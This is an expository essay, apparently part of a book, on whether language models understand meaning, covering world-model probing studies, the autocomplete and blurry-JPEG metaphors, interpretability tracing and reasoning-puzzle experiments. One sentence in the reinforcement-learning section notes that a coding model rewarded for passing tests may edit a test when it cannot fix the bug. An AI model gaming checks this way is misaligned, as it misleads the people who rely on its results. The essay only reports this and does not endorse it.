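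This defense applies to only one of the networks. In a network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes, the same method could reliably locate the taxi at only 17% of intersections. That network had learned the compass directions but hardly any of the map, so there is a good case for calling it a parrot. Both networks learned purely by predicting the next token, so the training objective alone does not determine whether a network learns a model of its world. It is hard to say which of the two a model trained on web text resembles more, since people's writing is neither random nor always as direct as possible.

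### Planets, and which model of the world to look for

Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained why, with a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, to output the force on each planet.

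The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers ran its predictions for five groups of solar systems through a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each group, and none was Newton's. One formula made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of the planet's mass. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on predictions from a simple comparison program that had been given the true masses, positions and speeds.

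Two papers from February 2026 dispute what this means. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read it with a simple probe. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. Fine-tuning can also teach a network the very thing being tested for. In a simulation of exploding stars, where their networks had failed to learn the physics, fine-tuning cut the average error from 140% to 18%. These results are a good reason to distrust this kind of test, whether a network passes or fails. However, the probe's estimates of the planetary force were still off by about 25%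 on average, and reading a force out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a different fault. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighboring tokens stand for neighboring places. Liu and colleagues gave new networks plain numbers instead, and varied how many past positions each network received. Networks that received the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly but the force only roughly, while those that received just the last two encoded the force almost exactly. The networks that received more positions also made better predictions.

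An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so the networks with the longer view did have a model of their world. They had Kepler's model, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested for Newton's. But the finding isn't entirely reassuring, because Newton's model, unlike Kepler's, carries over to new problems, and the networks could predict accurately without it. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that good prediction is necessary for understanding but doesn't guarantee it.

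### Models trained on ordinary text

These networks each learned a single subject from scratch, but some older evidence comes from models trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, one of the models that Bender and Koller had in mind. The study found that BERT's internal representations of color words partly matched the standard three-dimensional arrangement of colors, although BERT was trained only on text.

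A language model can also have such a representation without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed language models a long random walk over it, as a list of words. Inside the models, the words for neighboring squares moved closer together until their arrangement resembled the grid. The researchers then gave a few examples of a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, open-weight models such as Google's Gemma 3 got about 40% right. Some of them got more than 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The strongest commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but still made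 mistakes.

Some of the failure may be due to how researchers prompt the models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), which adapts the same task, reports that worked examples in the prompt can get models to use what they have represented.

The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues also included a small test of this sort. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could have recited Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are more than a year old. Students often fail in a similar way when they know a formula but don't recognize a problem that calls for it.

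### Three replies to "form cannot give meaning"

An internal map doesn't settle Bender and Koller's question, because they define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have answered them in several ways.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on contact with objects. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that reviews the debate, gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of words that nobody learns by looking at the thing they name. Text is full of the relations between such concepts. Piantadosi and Hill add that finding out whether a system has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each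 other, because its design, training data and training objective don't settle the question. If they are right, the octopus argument can't show that a model lacks meanings, because it relies on what the model was trained on.

Conceptual role accounts well for the meaning of "prime number" and less well for that of "left". Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the language would leave nearly all the relations between words the same. Text contains clues that distinguish the two, such as that most people write with their right hand, but it connects each clue only to other words.

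Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), accept that words need a connection to the world but deny that each speaker has to make it personally. People can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history that leads back to him. Language models learn from that community's texts, so their words may inherit the connection. An ant that happened to trace the letters "Peano" in sand would not have referred to anybody, because its marks would lack that history.

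The weak point is whether a speaker must also intend to join in. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of this view of names, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speakers they heard it from. Bender and Koller could say that a model lacks this intention. Yet it is hard to deny that a chatbot's sentence "Peano was born in 1858" is about Peano, and true. Bender's own position seems to require that such sentences be about something. In a 2023 lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, she asked that a person or organization be accountable for the content of synthetic text, and text has content only if it is about something. She could reply that readers supply the content, but they would do so according to the conventions of English, which is fairly close to what Mandelkern and Linzen propose.

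In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière ask how a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, could be about anything. They distinguish five senses of grounding and argue that the central one is referential, in which a causal history connects an internal state to a thing. They think training on human feedback strengthens this connection. For example, a rater who knows the capital of Mongolia marks down a wrong answer, so a standard from outside the text shapes the model's internal states. This correction is imperfect, because raters also reward flattery and miss errors. Mollo and Millière also think some models achieve referential grounding in limited areas without human feedback.

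Mollo and Millière decline to say whether a model with referential grounding understands language. The review *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of how much such grounding matters if that is left open. It might matter little to somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot understands them, but it matters more for the parrot claim, because a model whose internal states refer to things would not be working "without any reference to meaning".

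*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The best case for Bender and Koller

In the same 2023 lecture, Bender offered a replacement for the octopus. She asked whether you could learn Thai if you were alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, and somebody had removed every book that contained pictures or any language but Thai. You might find a translation of a novel you know well and work from that. Bender argues that the only strategies that work bring in information from outside the library. She notes that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone either. They need joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it.

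Bender's defenders can accept every Othello result. They can argue that the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, so a model that masters the form can recover the world it describes, whereas in English the message "I made a coconut catapult" doesn't determine anything about coconuts. Besides, Li and colleagues already knew that the activations stood for a board, and they trained their probe on true boards to find it. Othello-GPT has never encountered a disc. If the same lists of moves had recorded the steps of an industrial process that obeyed the same rules, the network would have been identical. The network has a structure, and people who know the game recognize what that structure represents. Bender's phrase about text, that coherence is in the eye of the beholder, would then apply to the activations as well.

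This argument is right about reference, and it is the best one available. But it does not show that models have no model of the world, because the edits changed the network's predictions, whatever we call the thing that was edited.

A second defense concerns action. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that static text records which things occur together but not what happens when somebody intervenes. For instance, text shows that people carry umbrellas on wet days, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. A model that learned only from such records may not reliably predict what would follow if one thing changed. The paper concedes that building actions into a model's design is not enough. The model also has to see the results of actions during training, or it can still mistake a correlation for a cause.

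### Whether models still see only form

Many current systems learn from more than text. Bender's Thai library thought experiment excludes illustrated books because pictures would let the visitor learn some Thai. A model trained on captioned photographs has the kind of evidence those books would provide. The coconut itself shapes how a photograph of it looks, so what people wrote is no longer the model's only link to coconuts. The model still lacks joint attention, because nobody is looking at the coconut with it.

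With tools, a language model can test its guesses and find that they are wrong. Bender said in the lecture that learning meaning requires access to the outside world, so that a learner can form guesses about what people intend and test them. An agent that edits a file and runs the tests is usually testing a guess about the program, and only sometimes one about what the user wanted. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so what it finds out lasts only as long as the text of that session, unless developers later train on the record.

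In reinforcement learning on code, the results of a model's actions change its parameters, because it learns from what its programs do as well as from what programs look like. This overcomes the objection about action, but only within programming. It also goes well beyond the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as a possible source of partial grounding.

The premise that models see only form therefore no longer holds for code, and it is much weaker than it was in 2020 for things that can be photographed. For the smell of a coconut, or what grief is like, a model has little to go on except what people have written, so the original argument still mostly holds.

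### Which part of the parrot claim survives

Othello-GPT and the taxi network that learned from wandering routes refute the claim that training on next-token prediction can only produce surface patterns. When researchers changed either model's internal representation of the world, its predictions changed to match.

Evidence that some models represent the world doesn't show that a given model represents a given subject well. The network trained on nearly shortest routes gave excellent directions with hardly any internal map of the streets, and a passenger wouldn't have noticed the problem until a closed street forced a detour. A model with an accurate map can also fail if it loses track of its position or doesn't use the map for a new task. Bender and her co-authors were right that fluent output can't distinguish these cases, and the experiments identify more exactly how a fluent model can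 fail.

Experiments probably won't settle the dispute over reference, because the two sides can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about what it takes for a word to be about something. None of these researchers tested for communicative intent, either. Othello-GPT predicts moves without trying to win, and finding a representation of the board inside it gives no reason to think that it intends to communicate.

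## Autocomplete: what predicting the next word does and does not explain

Email programs and phone keyboards have offered to finish people's sentences for years. Gmail's Smart Compose uses the day of the week, so it is more likely to suggest "good weekend" after "Have a" on a Friday than on a Tuesday. People who think chatbots are overrated see them as a larger version of the same feature and call them "fancy", "glorified" or "spicy" autocomplete, or "autocomplete on steroids". Their argument starts from the task engineers set the model, which was to predict the next word, whereas the parrot argument starts from what text leaves out.

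*Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson for general readers by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, gives a friendly version of the autocomplete comparison. Bergstrom and West describe a horse and a cow that eat their fill of grass and then return home to the ____. Most people fill the blank with "barn", and so does ChatGPT. They conclude that language models are "fundamentally" autocomplete systems, vastly more powerful than a phone's but similar in principle. The blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) is harsher, concluding that GPT-3 was nowhere near "smart" and recommending an interview with Gary Marcus.

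Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, is the critic most often associated with the comparison to autocomplete. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that OpenAI's new model had no idea what it was talking about. They tested it with a story in which somebody with a bad cold pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus later restated their claim in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, writing that statistical approximators, such as the smaller language models of the time, lack common sense and the ability to reason about causes. He would rather build systems that are centered on rich models of the world and learn from every source they can, as a child does.

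Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized this reasoning in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. As he reads it, Marcus thinks a system with a model of the world would never make such ridiculous mistakes, and a system without one would be something like a giant lookup table even if it got every question right. Alexander replied that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. For comparison, he asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The mistakes Marcus found were real evidence about GPT-3, but current chatbots no longer make the grape juice mistake, and the argument weakens as such mistakes disappear.

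### The argument from the training task

The word "autocomplete" suggests a shorter argument, which doesn't depend on finding mistakes:

1. Engineers trained the system to predict the next word.
2. So predicting the next word is all it does.
3. Predicting the next word takes no reasoning or planning.
4. So the system can't reason or plan.

Step 2 is true of a language model's output, which consists only of probabilities for the next token. But the conclusion follows only if step 2 is also true of how the model computes those probabilities, and step 1 doesn't support that. Pretraining rewards any internal computation that makes the actual next token more probable, whether it looks up common phrases or simulates the scene the text describes.

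In biology, simple pressures have often produced abilities that look quite unlike them. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) mentions Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. It would be odd to infer that a nutcracker has no memory because it "just looks for seeds".

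The best-known replies attack step 3. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the next word is the name. To predict that word well, a system would have to work out from the clues who did it, which takes a fair amount of reasoning.

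Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the same point more generally. He agreed that a chatbot is autocomplete, but said people hadn't thought through what a really good autocomplete would involve. He argued that you have to understand the text to predict the next word very well, so by training a system to do it "you're actually forcing it to understand".

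Training a model to predict the next word rewards reasoning but doesn't force the model to learn it. The detective example shows that a perfect predictor would need to solve the murder, but no model is a perfect predictor. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that has no idea who did it gives each name a probability of 0.1, so its loss on the token that names the murderer is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Solving the crime would reduce the loss by at most 2.3, which is 0.000023 per token over the whole book. That reward is tiny, and the model could get much of it by learning that the least likely suspect usually did it. Whether a given model learns the reasoning or the shortcut is an empirical question.

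In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that he spends much of his time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete himself, like a well-trained chatbot. If a professor can get through part of a meeting that way, producing good continuations doesn't always require much understanding at that moment.

Hinton has since added an argument about how the models make their predictions. R&D World reported that he told the Ai4 conference that he had introduced his first small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that modern models use a network of many layers to predict the next word from features of the words before it. Early autocomplete programs mostly counted phrases. Such a program can finish "poured the tea into the" if it has seen those words often, but not the rarer "poured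 the elderflower cordial into the". A network that has learned features of drinks and containers can treat the two sentences alike. Bergstrom and West's claim that the principle is similar is therefore right about the task but misleading about how modern models do it.

*Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a fair complaint about all such labels. "Just autocomplete" has some truth in it, but people use it to bring in further conclusions that are false or at least not obvious, such as that a model memorizes and can't handle anything new.

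### A rhyme chosen in advance

If the argument is right, a model won't decide what to say several words ahead, because its task doesn't require it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The network's neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a stand-in that uses 30 million "features" to reproduce roughly what the neurons do. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. This gave them a hypothesis about Claude, which they checked by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

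The researchers began with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". A system that had memorized a similar sentence could do that in one step. The tracing showed that features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", although the word "Texas" never appeared in the output. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model was using two routes at once, and the direct one was close to what the autocomplete label suggests.

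The poetry experiment used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, they expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change anywhere else in the prompt had no effect on the last word. When they repeated the insertion with 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the inserted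 word 70% of the time.

One of the researchers described an even smaller case in the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To give "An" a high probability and not "A", it must already have selected a word that begins with a vowel. So next-word prediction itself rewards looking ahead, at least a little.

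Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. They also acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026), which stress-tests the rhyme result on models with public weights, adds that they gave no figure for how hard they pushed on the features. A hard enough push towards "green" might produce the word whether or not the model normally works that way. However, the push worked only at the line break, where the tracing had located the plan. The plan also covered only a single line of verse. Even so, one good counterexample is enough to refute the autocomplete argument's conclusion that such a system can't plan at all.

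In another of the experiments, the autocomplete metaphor fits well with how Claude explains a sum, but not with how it calculates one. Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that gets the last digit exactly right. When asked how it did the sum, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic's researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to find its own way of calculating.

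### Where the old training shows

Because language models are trained to predict the next word, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They compare this effect to human back pain, which some biologists trace to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The same steps decode every sentence, so somebody who can decode one can decode any other. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less likely versions, they had another model replace some words with others of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing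 a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled the words of those versions to make very unlikely ones ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the very unlikely ones.

GPT-4's mistakes tended to be more sensible than the right answers. For one message, the correct decoding was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 gave "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

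Bayes' rule shows why. The best guess at a message depends on both how well each candidate fits the cipher text and how likely that candidate was beforehand. Suppose the cipher text favors the true sentence over a more ordinary one by only 20 to 1, because the model is slightly unsure of a few letters, while the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in English. Combining these gives odds of 5 to 1 in favor of the wrong sentence. A system that decoded the letters perfectly would not make this mistake, because no other candidate would fit. McCoy and colleagues suppose only that a good next-word predictor should behave much as if it performed this calculation, not that the network does so explicitly.

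The rarity of the task also mattered. GPT-4 did much worse with a cipher that shifts letters by 2 than with rot-13, which shifts them by 13. A shift of 2 is no harder, but it is about 60 times rarer on the internet, where puzzle fans use rot-13 to hide spoilers. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, GPT-4 gave the correct 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

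This is the best evidence for the autocomplete image, because it confirmed a surprising prediction based on that image. But McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they are claiming some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They used the simplest prompts, and note that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially.

In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the same ciphers to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. The gap of 45 percentage points was wider than GPT-4's 38, but o1 was far more accurate on both kinds of sentence. The rarity of the task also had almost no effect on its accuracy. For example, o1 made acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare exercise, with 99.9% accuracy.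 It did worse on rare tasks than on common ones only in harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. It also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

Researchers still use the effect. In the shift-cipher experiment in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (November 2026), models have to name the shift used in a cipher text that contains no meaningful evidence for any particular shift, so their answers reveal their built-in preferences.

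### Word problems, towers and river crossings

In two papers, Apple researchers argued that models match patterns where they appear to reason. The first, *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and five colleagues, turned some of a standard set of grade-school arithmetic problems into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the logic stayed the same. Most models scored lower on the new versions. Accuracy fell further, by as much as 65 percentage points, when a problem included a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those he picks on the last day are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five from the total. The researchers concluded that models copy the reasoning steps in their training data.

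Critics replied that the strongest models lost very little accuracy when only the names and numbers changed, and that chance could account for the drops in some others. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss. A pupil might make the same mistake, since everything in a school problem is usually there for a reason, but that explanation largely accepts that the models had learned what school problems are like. Training could remove this weakness without settling how the model reasons. The size of the loss also varied a great deal between models, which an argument that applies to every next-word predictor can't explain.

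Results on competition problems are another sign that models rely partly on memory. Shojaee and colleagues, in the second Apple paper, compared models on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse. A likely reason is that the 2024 problems were in their training data.

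That second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), used four puzzles of adjustable size instead of published problems. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks it takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models had to list every move, without writing or running a program, and a simulator checked the list. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well with fewer disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight. As the number of disks neared that point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, didn't help.

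In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large river puzzles are probably scarce on the web. McCoy and colleagues found much the same effect with rare ciphers.

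Newspapers covered the paper widely, and replies came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credited mostly to Claude Opus, pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. He also argued that the models were cutting long answers short, and one had written that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. But the program is a textbook exercise that appears all over the web, so writing it doesn't show much about reasoning.

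In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and responded to the objection about length. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the model typically made its first mistake around move 40, long before it could have run out of room. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with mixed results. The model broke down at about eight disks, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time. It did very well on solvable river crossings, reliably getting 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and had little trouble with the small puzzle that had defeated Claude 3.7 Sonnet a few months earlier.

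What remains to explain is why models fail at long, dull procedures that they can state correctly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, put it down to noise. At each step, a part of the network called attention picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. In a long list of nearly identical moves it picks them out slightly wrongly, the small errors add up, and when the total crosses a threshold the model outputs a wrong token. From this they derived a formula for accuracy that depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, q. When q is 2 it reduces to

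accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>

With a noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, though the mechanism is the same throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one, for which they had to modify the problem. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, but the data are public.

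If the trouble is noise, engineers should be able to correct it as they do in telephone lines and computer memory. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did so on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the software gave a language model only the current position and asked for the next move in separate calls, until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of any other. If a model is right 99% of the time and the lead has to be four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 100 million, and the chance of any mistake in the whole run is about 1%. They completed the puzzle without an error, and found that fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough.

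They had given the system the division into steps, so the result doesn't show whether a model could have worked out the solution. It does show that the failure at eight disks comes from unreliability, as it would for a person reciting a thousand moves from memory. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models have found research-level proofs. That is hard to reconcile with Shojaee and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models face fundamental barriers.

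### What reinforcement learning changes

The first step of the autocomplete argument is also out of date. Engineers still pretrain a model to predict text, but they then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers. The model's probabilities then reflect which tokens tend to lead to rewarded answers, as well as which are likely in ordinary text, though it still produces one token at a time.

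In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A model trained only to imitate people's replies should give "10" a high probability, because many people write it. If the model is then rewarded for correct answers, it learns to give "10" a probability near zero. After enough of this training, the model still chooses a next word, but its probabilities no longer estimate what any writer would put next.

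*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares language generation to chess, with each move as a token and each game as a sentence. One could train a network to predict the moves in games that people have played, or reward it for winning. Either network would output one move at a time, but only the first would be an autocomplete for chess. Rewarding wins would directly push the second to play better than the people it had learned from. The tutorial suggests that this shift, from minimizing prediction error alone to maximizing reward, may account for much of o1's improvement.

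The reward also comes at the end of an attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. If an attempt succeeds because the model stopped halfway to check a result and found a mistake, training makes that check more likely next time. Pretraining encourages looking ahead only when it helps predict existing text, as with "An astronomer", whereas reinforcement learning encourages whatever leads to a reward later. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore most misleading about the systems that have had the most reinforcement learning.

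A skeptic can object that reinforcement learning only brings out what the pretrained model could already write. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by giving ordinary models as many tokens as reasoning models, spread over many attempts, and counting a success if any attempt was right. The ordinary models caught up on an older set of mathematics problems but fell behind on newer competition problems, and the reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. The objection is therefore partly right, at least for models of early 2025. Even where it holds, a model that finds the answer once in a hundred tries isn't much use to somebody who can't tell which try was right.

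Pretraining still affects a model's behavior after later training, as o1's trouble with unlikely sentences showed. McCoy and colleagues sensibly conclude that predicting a system's behavior requires considering every kind of training it has had. The autocomplete metaphor describes only pretraining, so it helps predict a drift towards the usual answer but not the mistakes that come from training with rewards. For example, a coding model rewarded for making tests pass may edit a test when it can't fix the bug. Someone who thought of the model as autocomplete wouldn't think to check for this, because it isn't the most likely continuation of a programmer's work.

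## A blurry JPEG of the web: language models as compression

Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) is about what happens to the text a language model learns from, whereas the parrot and autocomplete metaphors are about how the model produces text. Chiang, a science-fiction writer, proposed that ChatGPT is a compressed copy of the web that has lost detail, like a small JPEG of a photograph.

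### The photocopier that changed numbers

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house and noticed that the copy labeled three rooms as 14.13 square meters each. The original gave their areas as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42. The workers called in the computer scientist David Kriesel. Modern Xerox machines scan a page and compress the image before printing it, and their copier saved space by storing a single copy of any patches that looked alike. It had treated the three labels as alike and printed the first one in all three places.

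A zip file is lossless, so a computer can rebuild the original exactly. A JPEG is lossy. It leaves out detail, such as slight changes of color, so a computer can rebuild only an approximation. The damage is easy to see when a photo is compressed too much, but the copier's errors were hard to notice because the wrong numbers were sharp.

Chiang asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet forever and want to save all the text on the web, but their server has only 1% of the space needed. They write a program that stores statistical regularities in the text instead of the words themselves, so nobody can look up an exact quotation. They then add a way to ask questions and get the gist. Chiang thinks this sounds a lot like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's blurriness takes the form of paraphrase, which reads as smoothly as the original text.

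On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts, like the wrong room sizes on the copier's floor plans. A program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it must make up much of the result. Losing the exact wording also makes ChatGPT look cleverer. If it answered every question with a word-for-word quotation, people would think of it as a slightly better search engine, but because it rephrases, it resembles a student who has understood the book.

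Compression explains hallucinations about obscure facts well. Training keeps what lowers prediction error, and a birthday that appears on one web page barely lowers it, so the model is likely to lose it. Compression doesn't explain why the model then gives a wrong date confidently, since it could learn to say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame the way developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Better grading could reduce confident guessing without increasing how much the model can store.

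Chiang takes seriously the idea that compression can lead to understanding. Since 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for losslessly compressing a particular gigabyte of Wikipedia into less space than the previous winner did. Zipping the text reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Hutter believes the greatest compression requires understanding the text. Chiang illustrates this with a file of a million worked sums. Any compression program could shrink it, but the smallest version would probably be the code for a calculator, which could also do sums that aren't in the file.

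Chiang doubted that language models had got that far. GPT-3 nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers. Its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the one, even though the web is full of explanations of how to do so. He concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and he suspected much the same of its grasp of economics.

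Because a JPEG gets a little worse each time someone resaves it, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep ChatGPT's output out of the training text for GPT-4. He wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if a model produced text good enough to train its successors, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

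The link between language models and compression is literal. Any program that predicts text can also compress it, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The better it predicts, the smaller the file. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits (binary digits), so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

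Suppose a model reads "Paris is in France" and gives the four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1/64 | 6 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| in | 1/8 | 3 |
| France | 1/2 | 1 |

The sentence takes 12 bits to encode. Without a model, each token from a vocabulary of 65,536 would take 16 bits, and the sentence would take 64. A model that had learned grammar but no geography might give "France" a probability of only 1/32, so the word would take 5 bits and the sentence 16. A model that has also learned that Paris is in France saves 4 bits here, and it saves some whenever the subject comes up.

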